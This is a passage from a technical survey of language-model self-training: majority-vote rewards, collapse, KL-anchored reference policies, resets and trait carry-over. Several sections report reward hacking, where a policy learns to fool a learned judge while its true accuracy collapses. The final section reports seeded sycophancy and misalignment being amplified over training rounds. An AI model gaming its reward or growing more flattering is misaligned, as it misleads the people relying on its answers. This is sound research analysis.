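Length matters even more, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If the top answer has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, its probability is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%, and it turns up about once in 150 samples. At 0.95 per token, it turns up less than once in 10¹¹ samples, so finding it takes about a billion times as many samples.

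Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this cost in general if it learns about the starting policy only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities. To succeed on all but a share ε of questions, it needs at least

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon))}$$

samples in the worst case, where |Π| is again the number of policies that training can choose from. The simple method comes close to this minimum. A variant that decides how many answers to draw for each question can do better, and its cost grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

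These numbers apply when the target is one exact text. Huang and colleagues also analyse a relaxed target, which accepts answers almost as probable as the top one and requires much less coverage. A majority vote avoids most of the problem because it adds up the probability of every text with the same final answer. The answer 42 can have a probability of 0.60 even if no single solution has a probability above one in a billion.

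### What exploration adds

Reinforcement learning can pursue the same target by rewarding probable answers and charging a KL penalty for leaving the starting policy. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_\beta^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, this cubes every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the policy gave the correct answer A a probability of 5%, and the wrong answers B and C 60% and 35%. Cubing and rescaling raises B to 83% and lowers A to 0.05%. A smaller β moves the policy even closer to certainty about B.

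Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage if it explores by deliberately trying answers whose probability it can't yet predict well. In their example, a policy computes each answer's probability from d known features of the text. A few informative answers can then reveal how the policy weights the features, and so which answer it would rate highest, even if that answer has never appeared in a sample. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d, while the simple method can need exponentially many.

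The lower bound still holds, because it covers policies without this structure. The exploration result also requires a clear margin between the policy's highest-rated answer and its second-highest. Huang and colleagues describe the example as quite stylised, since anyone who knew the weights could write down the sharpened policy directly. Exploration finds only the answer that the starting policy rates highest, so a better search won't help if that answer is wrong.

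The first experiments tested the signal without training. They drew 50 answers per question from models such as Phi-3.5-Mini and Mistral-7B, all from 2024 or earlier, and kept the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat picking the most probable token at each step. With weak models, probability was a poor guide to correctness, and GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on GSM8K because the method chose short answers with too little reasoning. Voting, or dividing the log-probability by length, generally gave larger gains.

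Fine-tuning on the selected answers then raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH, but only 1.8% on GSM8K, relative to its step-by-step answers before training. These results somewhat overstate the gain to expect, since Huang and colleagues trained only on combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run, which can't be identified without known answers.

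### Whether more rounds erase a poor start

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round from a fixed starting policy. Fu and colleagues extend the analysis to repeated rounds and claim that dependence on the starting policy shrinks exponentially. If so, a developer could make up for a poor starting policy by running more rounds.

They use the same coverage coefficient but call it the policy condition number, κ₀. For one round with n samples, they prove that in a hard case any method fails on a share of questions of at least

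$$\mathbb{P}\left[\pi_1(y_1^*\mid x)\le \tfrac12\right]\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A policy with a hundred times the κ₀ therefore needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee.

For T rounds, let F_T be the share of questions on which the final policy gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Their upper bound on it is

$$F_T\lesssim\frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\left(1+\sqrt{cn}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

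γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up, and c is the lowest probability the policy gives its own top answer on any question in any round. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues describe what remains, 1/√c, as independent of the starting policy.

This theorem defines success as confidence in the top answer y*_T, which is whatever answer the policy prefers after the last round, whether or not it is correct. If the policy in the earlier example ends by giving the wrong answer B every time, that is complete success under this definition. So is a policy that gives one memorised sentence in reply to every question. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit any external preference, but they still present the result as an explanation of why models improve.

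The claim about the start has a separate problem. Fu and colleagues define c as a minimum over all rounds from 0 to T, and round 0 is the starting policy. So 1/c is at least as large as 1/π₀(y*₀|x) for every question x. Since κ₀ is the average of those values, it can't exceed 1/c, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt c}\ge\sqrt{\kappa_0}$$

The term that is supposedly independent of the starting policy is never smaller than the term that fades with more rounds. Suppose the starting policy gives its top answer a probability of 1% on every question, so κ₀ is 100, and let c take its highest possible value, 0.01. With 10,000 samples per round, B_T is 20 after one round, 10.9 after three and 10.1 after five. More rounds can't bring it below 10. In general, extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

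Their formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the influence of the start shows the same thing. It requires T to exceed a multiple of log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)). Because cκ₀ is at most 1, this ratio is never positive, so by the formula the influence would be negligible before training begins.

A different theorem could leave the first rounds out of the minimum, but it would need a proof that a policy with a poor start becomes confident. The current bound includes that confidence in its constants, and it doesn't show that more rounds can make up for a poor start. It also uses sequence probability as the reward, so it doesn't cover a model that judges answers through a separate prompt.

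### Early gains, then collapse

To test what repeated voting does to a real model, Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with seven billion parameters, on three collections of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from the DAPO dataset, which are mostly competition problems. Each update used 16 problems. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another competition.

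Peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy with each collection. With MATH and the older AIME problems, the self-trained model matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the true answers. With DAPO, the two models improved at the same rate at first. After about 400 to 600 steps, the self-trained model peaked at about 75% of the other model's final accuracy and then got much worse. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

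The calculation with 100 questions predicts that accuracy levels off, but a network's accuracy can collapse because all questions share the same weights. The network can match the majority vote every time by learning to give the same final answer to all questions, which may be easier than solving hard problems. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model wrote incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question.

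In the training records, the vote reward and the distance from the starting policy both jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell. A rising reward alone doesn't indicate collapse, because agreement also rises when training goes well, as in the table above. A developer can recognize collapse when agreement rises while accuracy falls on questions with known answers. If no answers are known, the developer can at least count how often unrelated questions get the same final answer.

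Some of the early improvement may not come from the vote, since even random rewards have raised scores for some Qwen models. Whether voting helps also depends on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that voting helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths and science but not models without specialised maths training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's confidence in its own text led to collapse in every setting tested.

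Specialised training may not be necessary, however. Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger, general-purpose model. It remained stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO. How hard the questions are for the model may matter more than whether it has had specialised training.

### Ways to prevent or delay the collapse

The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early. They held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. A held-out set this small can reveal a collapse, but it can't reliably detect a drop of two or three points.

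Another remedy is to take all the votes before training starts and keep them as fixed labels. This made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes. With fixed labels, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on questions whose label is 1, so this shortcut no longer earns a high reward. However, the labels keep the starting policy's mistakes even if the policy improves.

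Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They chose these either by the starting model's true success rate or by how often its answers agreed, a measure that doesn't require known answers. Either way, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data and did about as well as a model trained on all the problems with true answers. Agreement quickly reached about 90%, so little signal remained to push the model towards the shortcut. The researchers warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

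Training by vote on the test questions themselves was also stable. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's attempts at almost every question soon agreed on one answer, and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues think that a small set lets the model settle on a separate answer for each question before it learns a shortcut. After that, all attempts agree and the vote no longer changes the policy.

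### Voting with programs

Programs allow a stronger kind of vote, because a computer can run them. In *UCoder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models write programming problems, about 100 tests for each, and many candidate solutions. They ran the candidates and dropped those that often failed to execute. They then grouped the rest by which tests they passed, chose a solution from the largest group, and fine-tuned on it.

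Running the code adds information from outside the policy, but the expected test results still come from the model. Wu and colleagues argue that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. This holds for random errors, but if the model misinterprets a problem it wrote, the same mistake can appear in both the tests and most of the solutions, and the largest group of matching solutions will be wrong.

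Wu and colleagues ran six rounds with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. For each size, the table compares accuracy after initial training on seed data, before the first round, with accuracy in the round they selected as best.

| Benchmark | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 77.4 → 83.5 | 83.5 → 87.8 | 86.0 → 89.0 |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 72.0 → 85.2 | 75.9 → 86.5 | 86.2 → 89.7 |
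| BigCodeBench Complete | 44.4 → 52.0 | 53.3 → 53.9 | 54.8 → 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 13.0 → 22.9 | 22.1 → 20.6 | 22.1 → 21.4 |
| FullStackBench | 40.2 → 51.3 | 50.1 → 52.5 | 53.0 → 53.4 |

The smallest model gained most, and it ended close to or above the 14-billion-parameter model's starting accuracy on all five benchmarks. A weaker start didn't prevent improvement here, perhaps because the seed training had already made all three models fairly capable. The larger models had less room to improve on the easy benchmarks, but that can't explain why they got slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, where they failed more than three-quarters of the problems. The problems they wrote for themselves may have been too easy to teach them anything about hard ones.

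Progress was also uneven. The smallest model reached 51.3% on BigCodeBench after one round, dropped to 44.7% in the next and recovered only in the fifth. Its scores after rounds two and four are identical on all ten measures that Wu and colleagues report, which may be an error in their table. Choosing the best round also relies on benchmark scores that a developer without a checker wouldn't have.

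### Using self-written answers as hints

A wrong answer does less damage if the model treats it as a hint instead of a target. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, gave Gemma 4 models only a list of topics, such as abstract algebra. Each model wrote its own questions, each with reasoning and an answer. It kept a question only if it reached the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, and once more after rewording the question. It also dropped questions it already answered the same way every time.

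Training then worked much as in SDPO, with a teacher version of the model guiding a student version token by token. Here the teacher's extra information was the self-written reasoning and answer. If this hint contained an error that the teacher found implausible, the teacher could mostly ignore it.

The smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, went from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Fine-tuning directly on the same self-written answers reached 38.3%, and GRPO with a reward for matching them reached 37.3%. When the model could reason first, its score rose only from 69.9% to 71.1%. Much of the gain without reasoning may therefore come from learning to answer directly questions it could already solve by reasoning. But accuracy on GSM8K, which Sick and colleagues tested only with reasoning, still rose from 72.7%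 to 80.9%.

They also tested the effect of wrong answers by turning the filters off and replacing 75% of the self-written answers with wrong ones. Direct fine-tuning fell to 33.1% on MMLU, below the starting model, while the teacher method still reached 40.8%. In a separate test, however, a teacher with no hint reached 40.6%, so most of the remaining gain probably didn't come from the hints. The teacher method limits the harm from bad answers, but its full benefit still depends on good ones.

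The teacher's weights were a slow average of the student's, which kept one bad batch from changing the target. When the teacher copied the student after every update, accuracy reached only 38.1%. With the slow average, accuracy peaked at 47.7% after seven rounds, then stopped improving but did not collapse, and was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds. Training on a mixture of topics from three benchmarks weakened skills outside those topics, lowering accuracy on a separate set of maths problems from 56.5% to 51.6%.

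Sick and colleagues note that their filter measures consistency, so an error the model repeats every time still enters training. They also leave open how to decide, without known answers, when to stop training. Their comparison of 7, 12 and 20 rounds relied on MMLU's answer key.

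## Using and updating an imperfect reference policy

A learner can use a reference policy as a teacher or as an anchor. As a teacher, the reference policy supplies actions in situations the learner reaches, or finishes attempts the learner began. As an anchor, it supplies only probabilities, and the KL penalty discourages the learner from moving away from them. When the reference policy is poor, it recommends bad actions as a teacher, and as an anchor it gives good answers little probability, so the penalty for adopting them is large.

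### Teaching the learner in its own situations

A learner that only copies demonstrations may do badly after its first mistake, because one mistake can lead to others. If the learner disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the situations the teacher meets, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, this bound is 10 mistakes per attempt, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

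Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the teacher's advice in the situations that the learner reaches. The learner acts, and the developer records what the teacher would have done at each step. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

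J is the total cost of an attempt, and ε_N is the lowest error any single policy could achieve on the situations met during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the teacher can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

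This guarantee compares the learner only with its teacher. If the teacher performs badly, DAgger guarantees only that the learner won't do much worse.

### Letting the learner finish its own attempts

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, asked whether a learner can still benefit from a poor reference. Their method is LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). One of their tasks was parsing, in which the learner works out, one decision at a time, how the words of a sentence depend on one another.

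For each decision in a training sentence, LOLS has the learner make all the earlier decisions, a stage called the roll-in. It then tries every possible next action and completes the parse after each one, a stage called the roll-out. The reference completes the parse with probability m; otherwise the learner does. LOLS compares each finished parse with the correct one to calculate how much worse each action turned out than the best action. Training then makes the learner favour actions that lead to better parses.

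The learner has to do the roll-in because a good reference would lead only to good situations, and the learner would never practise recovering from its own mistakes. The choice of roll-out policy matters when the reference is poor. Suppose action A leads to a loss of 1 whatever happens next, while action B leads to a loss of 0 with the right follow-up. If the reference always chooses the wrong follow-up and ends with a loss of 1.01, its roll-outs will favour A. The learner's own roll-outs can show the value of B once it has learned the follow-up. But if the learner does all the roll-outs, it gets no help from the reference and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues describe as much harder.

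They prove that the average policy from training, π̄, satisfies

$$m\,[J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})]+(1-m)\sum_{t=1}^{T}[J(\bar\pi)-J_t]\le T\delta$$

J is now the expected loss, and J_t is the lowest expected loss possible when another policy makes decision t and π̄ makes all the others. The term δ measures training error.

Let m be one half and δ be close to zero. If the learner does about as well as the reference, the sum must be close to zero, so changing any one decision would hardly help. If the learner's loss is 0.2 below the reference's, single changes could still offer gains that total 0.2. With a poor reference, the learner therefore either does clearly better than the reference or reaches a policy that no single change improves much. That policy can still be far from the best one, because some improvements require two decisions to change together.

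With mixed roll-outs, the guarantee's δ term need not shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. Chang and colleagues also prove that, from an arbitrary start, a method that changes one decision at a time can need on the order of 2^T updates to reach a local optimum for a sequence of T decisions. For 30 decisions, that is about a billion updates. The proof uses a specially constructed loss and does not apply to losses that only count wrong decisions.

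In the parsing experiments, the learner did much better than this worst case. The table gives the percentage of words linked to the correct parent when the learner did the roll-in.

| Quality of the reference | Reference does the roll-out | Mixture, m = 0.5 | Learner does the roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary legal actions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

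Replacing an optimal reference with one that acts arbitrarily lowered the score by 14.9 points when the reference did all the roll-outs, but by only 1.1 points with the mixture. The runs in the last column did not use the reference, so the differences between them are presumably noise. The mixture with the arbitrary reference scored 1.9 points higher than the learner alone. Perhaps even a random completion shows which decisions are harmful, because a wrong link stays in the parse whichever policy completes it.

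Mixing can also lower accuracy if the reference is already optimal. When Chang and colleagues trained a model to label parts of speech, accuracy was 95.61% with roll-outs by an optimal reference and 94.13% with the mixture.

LOLS would take a lot of computation for a language model, which has many thousands of possible next tokens at each step. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts it by replacing the mixture with two stages. The model first trains for a set number of iterations on estimates that rely on the reference, then switches to a form of reinforcement learning.

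### Starting attempts in the right places

A learner may rarely reach the situations where it most needs practice. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) give the example of a row of 50 positions with a goal at the right end. Two of the three actions move left and one moves right. A policy that acts at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, the best estimate of the policy gradient is zero. Kakade and Langford point out that this estimate is accurate in size, because the true gradient is tiny, but doesn't show which way to change the policy.

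Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, assumes that the developer can start attempts from a chosen spread of situations, μ, called the restart distribution. In each round, a separate learning procedure proposes a policy π′ that usually picks better actions than the current one. The algorithm mixes in a small amount of it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'$$

A small α matters because π′ may choose well in most situations and very badly in a few. If the proposals come within ε of the best available and rewards lie between 0 and R, then with high probability every update improves average performance from μ, and the algorithm stops within 72R²/ε² rounds. From the task's usual starting point, the final policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most

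$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where γ is the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay, and d*(s) is the weighted share of time that an optimal policy spends in situation s.

The quality of the starting policy appears in neither bound, but μ must cover the situations that an optimal policy visits. If that policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that receives 0.01% of the restarts, the last factor is at least 1,000. If the situation receives no restarts, the bound is infinite.

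Langford's web page *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis* describes this demanding requirement as access to an oracle for the optimal state distribution, which a developer won't normally have. For maths problems, PrefixRL's partial solutions are a practical substitute, because they let a model start halfway through a solution that it would almost never reach by itself.

### What the KL penalty allows in one step

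With an anchor, training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a policy:

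$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and KL is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show the result, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same argument to sequences of actions.

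If the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, a full step multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, that is e⁵, or about 148. The developer can then reset the reference to the newly trained policy and repeat the step.

| Starting probability of the correct answer | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |
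| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed reference, training would stop at the first column of results. Resets allow it to continue, and each one multiplies the odds by 148 again. After T steps, the policy is

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{Tr(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/T)}$$

so T steps with resets between them lead to the same policy as a single step with a penalty of β/T. In this ideal case, resets can't reach anything that a weaker penalty couldn't.

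According to the formula, a poor start should hardly matter. The number of steps needed to bring the correct answer to 50% probability is β times the logarithm of the initial odds against it. If the correct answer is already rare, making it a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 steps when β is 0.2.

### Why practice is harder than the formula

The formula requires the reward of every possible answer, but in real training only sampled answers receive rewards. If a rare correct answer becomes a thousand times rarer, finding it takes about a thousand times as many samples. Until one is sampled, the policy stays the same, so resetting the reference to it has no effect.

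A reset can also make an accidental loss permanent. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, but a run of unlucky batches has lowered it to 0.01% in the current policy. With the old reference and β = 0.2, the correct answer still has a probability of 89% at the optimum. If the developer resets the reference to the current policy, that probability falls to 1.5%.

### How resets compound reward errors

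Resets multiply the effect of a faulty reward as well as a good one. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a reward of 1, one wrong answer 1.1 and everything else 0. The policy initially gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the overrated one 1%. With β = 0.2, the first step raises the correct answer's probability to 82%. That probability then falls to 79% after the second step, 69% after the third, 45% after the fifth and 6% after the tenth, as the overrated answer becomes more likely.

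Each step multiplies the wrong answer's advantage by e^(0.1/0.2), or 1.65. This is barely visible in the first step, when both answers gain probability from all the others, but ten steps multiply the advantage by 148. A fixed reference would have kept the policy near 82%. A single step with β = 0.02 would have done as much damage as the ten steps with β = 0.2.

If the two answers earned the same reward, resets would preserve the ratio of their probabilities, as repeated filtering does. Learned reward models and judges are riskier because they can score a wrong answer higher than the right one, even if only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same risk in image generators, where repeatedly updating the reference can accumulate the tilt towards high-reward outputs.

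In experiments, however, resets and weaker penalties are not fully interchangeable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same equivalence but find that resets lead to a significantly higher true reward than a lower β. They argue that resets steer training towards flat regions, where a small change to the policy barely changes its reward, and that reward models are more accurate there. The formula describes only the policy that perfect optimisation would reach, so two training runs with the same ideal end point can still stop at different policies.

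### Replacing the demonstrator

If the reference learned from poor demonstrations, a developer can improve the demonstrations and train a new reference on them. *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this on control tasks. Policies usually learn such tasks by imitating demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to the policy learned by imitation.

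The penalty stabilises training but also limits how far the policy can improve on its demonstrator. For tasks where the reward depends only on the situation, Gong and colleagues prove that

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})|\le r_{\max}\sqrt{2H\cdot\text{KL}}$$

where J is the average reward, r_max is the largest reward in absolute size and H is the number of steps. This bound tells us little at the distances in their experiments. On one task, with the penalty they used for the main comparison, the KL was 1.28. Even for an attempt of only ten steps, the bound would then be five times the largest reward, although the average rewards of two policies can't differ by more than twice that amount. The evidence that the penalty held back learning comes from the experiments.

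The IRPO method trains an imitation policy on the demonstrations and uses it as both the starting point and the reference for reinforcement learning. The improved policy then produces new demonstrations, which replace worse ones in the data. The next iteration trains a fresh imitation policy on the revised data. The table compares IRPO after two iterations with other ways of handling the reference. Halfcheetah and Hopper are simulated running robots, Reach is a robot arm, and the last column gives a simulated fixed-wing drone's success rate at reaching a given orientation. Higher is better in every column.

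| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Reach | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 17% |
| Fixed reference | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 38% |
| Fixed reference, fading penalty | 6,850 | 2,587 | −9.3 | 30% |
| Moving-average reference | 6,955 | 2,656 | −7.4 | 32% |
| IRPO | 7,678 | 3,045 | −5.3 | 54% |

IRPO had the best result on every task, but part of its advantage came from a poorly chosen penalty for the fixed reference. When Gong and colleagues made that penalty ten times weaker on Reach, the fixed reference scored −2.9, better than IRPO's result in the table. On Halfcheetah, a weaker penalty raised the fixed reference's score to about 7,400. The evidence for IRPO is stronger on Hopper and the drone, where no tested penalty raised the fixed reference's score above the values in the table.

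Hopper also shows that the penalty can be too weak. At the weakest setting tested there, the policy scored 1,626, slightly below the imitation policy it started from.

On the drone task, Gong and colleagues also compared IRPO with continuing from the improved policy and using it as the next reference, which is effectively an ordinary reset. Training a new imitation policy on the new demonstrations worked better, even though that policy could start the next iteration with a lower success rate than the one it replaced. They attribute this to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early, low-quality experience. The old weights keep the effects of that experience, and a new imitation policy trained on better data is less affected by it.

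The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Most of the drone's demonstrations came from a simple automatic controller. The success rate was 38% in the first iteration. Adding new flights without selecting among them raised it to 43% in the second, while keeping the shorter flights raised it to 54%. Preferring smoother flights gave 42%, so a plausible selection rule may work no better than no selection.

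A strong penalty for departing from the reference is also more useful once the reference is good enough. The drone did best with a weak penalty of 0.001 in the first iteration and with 0.1 in the next three, as the demonstrations improved. Its success rate reached 72% by the fourth iteration.

### Fixed, reset and moving references

Developers of language models have tried several ways to update the reference policy. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) resets it in every round of preference training, so that each new model trains against the previous one. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference, and its developers claim that the method produces new abilities.

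A moving average updates the reference a little after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

where θ stands for the learner's weights and η is slightly below 1. TR-DPO, a variant of DPO from 2024, had already used a reference of this kind when Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, applied the idea to reasoning models and search agents.

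Their equations show how a moving reference differs from a fixed one. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction with constant force. Let a be the learning rate and λ a measure of how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in that direction. Once the distance between learner and reference settles, the learner moves at

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+a\beta\lambda}$$

times the speed it would have without a penalty. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1, so the speed drops to zero and the learner stops. If η is 0.99 and aβλ is 0.01, the learner keeps moving at half speed. A fixed reference limits how far the policy can go, but a moving average only limits how fast it gets there. Over a long run, it offers no more protection against a faulty reward than repeated resets do.

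A moving reference can also make training unstable. Zhang and Ba show that, if the reward's push and the policy's sensitivity change slowly, the distance between learner and reference remains stable only when aβλ is below 1 + η for the most sensitive direction. When aβλ is between η and 1 + η, the distance oscillates before it settles.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The gains were much larger for a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA and from 12.8% to 34.7% on Bamboogle, another question set. But the method also changes how training calculates the penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the moving reference.

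Reasoning models write long answers, so it matters how the penalty for departing from the reference is calculated. TR-DPO applied the penalty to the whole answer, so training could discourage an early token because later tokens had departed from the reference. Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own departure, and found that penalising whole sequences did not help on reasoning and agent tasks.

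### When to keep, reset or drop the reference

A fixed reference is the safest choice if the reward comes from a learned model, a judge or the policy's own votes, especially if the developer has few known answers to use in detecting a decline. It won't correct a reward that gives higher scores to wrong answers, but it limits how far the policy can shift toward them. The developer should choose the reference for its coverage as well as its accuracy, because the penalty for moving away from the reference makes any answer to which it assigns low probability hard to learn.

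A reset makes sense if the reward is reliable and the penalty is limiting the policy's improvement. To test this, the developer can continue training briefly from the same checkpoint with half the β, which in theory lets the policy move about as far as one reset would. If accuracy on held-out questions rises, a reset will probably help too. If it doesn't, the policy may be getting too few correct samples, and new demonstrations or easier questions are more likely to help. The new reference should be the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy, which may not be the latest. The developer should also save the old reference in case accuracy later falls.

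Ackermann and colleagues cite the recent GLM-4.5 and Olmo projects, which dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and a rule that compares the final answer with a known one is harder to exploit than a learned reward. With a reward model or a language model as judge, dropping the penalty risks reward hacking, where the policy earns a high reward by exploiting the reward's mistakes.

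Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with one on the size of the gradient, which favours flat regions without tying the policy to its start. In one experiment, they trained a small model on GSM8K using a somewhat larger judge that could see the correct answers. The gradient grew sharply just as the model began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this and produced a better model. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and it doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward is wrong.

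Dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference policy isn't always safe, even when the reward is exact. In Hopper, the simulator measured the reward without error, but reinforcement learning with almost no penalty left the policy no better than imitation alone. Before dropping the penalty, a developer should compare short runs with and without it on held-out tasks, including some that test skills the starting policy already had.

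## Checking which traits of the start carry over

A checker accepts answers because they are correct, but their tone, length and any opinions they express also go into the training data. A policy can therefore become more flattering as well as better at maths over several rounds, even though nobody selected for flattery.

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers flatter the user. If flattering answers pass the filter as often as the others, they make up 30% of the training data, and a model that copies the data exactly will also flatter 30% of the time.

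A trait fades over successive rounds if each round copies it incompletely. Suppose warm-up data raised the flattery rate from 10% to 30%, and each round retrains the model from before the warm-up on the previous round's outputs. If training closes only 80% of the gap between that model's flattery rate and the rate in the data, flattery falls to 26% after one round, 23% after two and 20% after three.

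A trait grows steadily only if something in the loop favours it. If a grader accepts 60% of flattering answers and 40% of the others, the flattering share of answers rises from 30% to 39% in one round and to 59% in three. Keeping only the most probable answer to each question can have a larger effect, raising a trait's share from 55% to 100%.

### Seven seeded traits

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a trait when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) Small seed datasets gave each model one of seven traits: a mystical tone called bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or misalignment, which was seeded with risky financial advice.

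GPT-4o-mini read each model's answers to 12 questions per trait and scored them from 1 to 100, separately for strength of the trait and coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified in a run if its score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. They chose this threshold to stay above the random variation between runs.

| Training method | Models | Each round starts from | Result |
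|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.3-70B | Initial model | Mostly persistence or decay |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Qwen3-8B and 32B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, continued | Qwen3-4B | Previous round's model | Strong growth for optimism and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |
| DPO, restarted | Qwen3-4B | Initial model | Almost no amplification |

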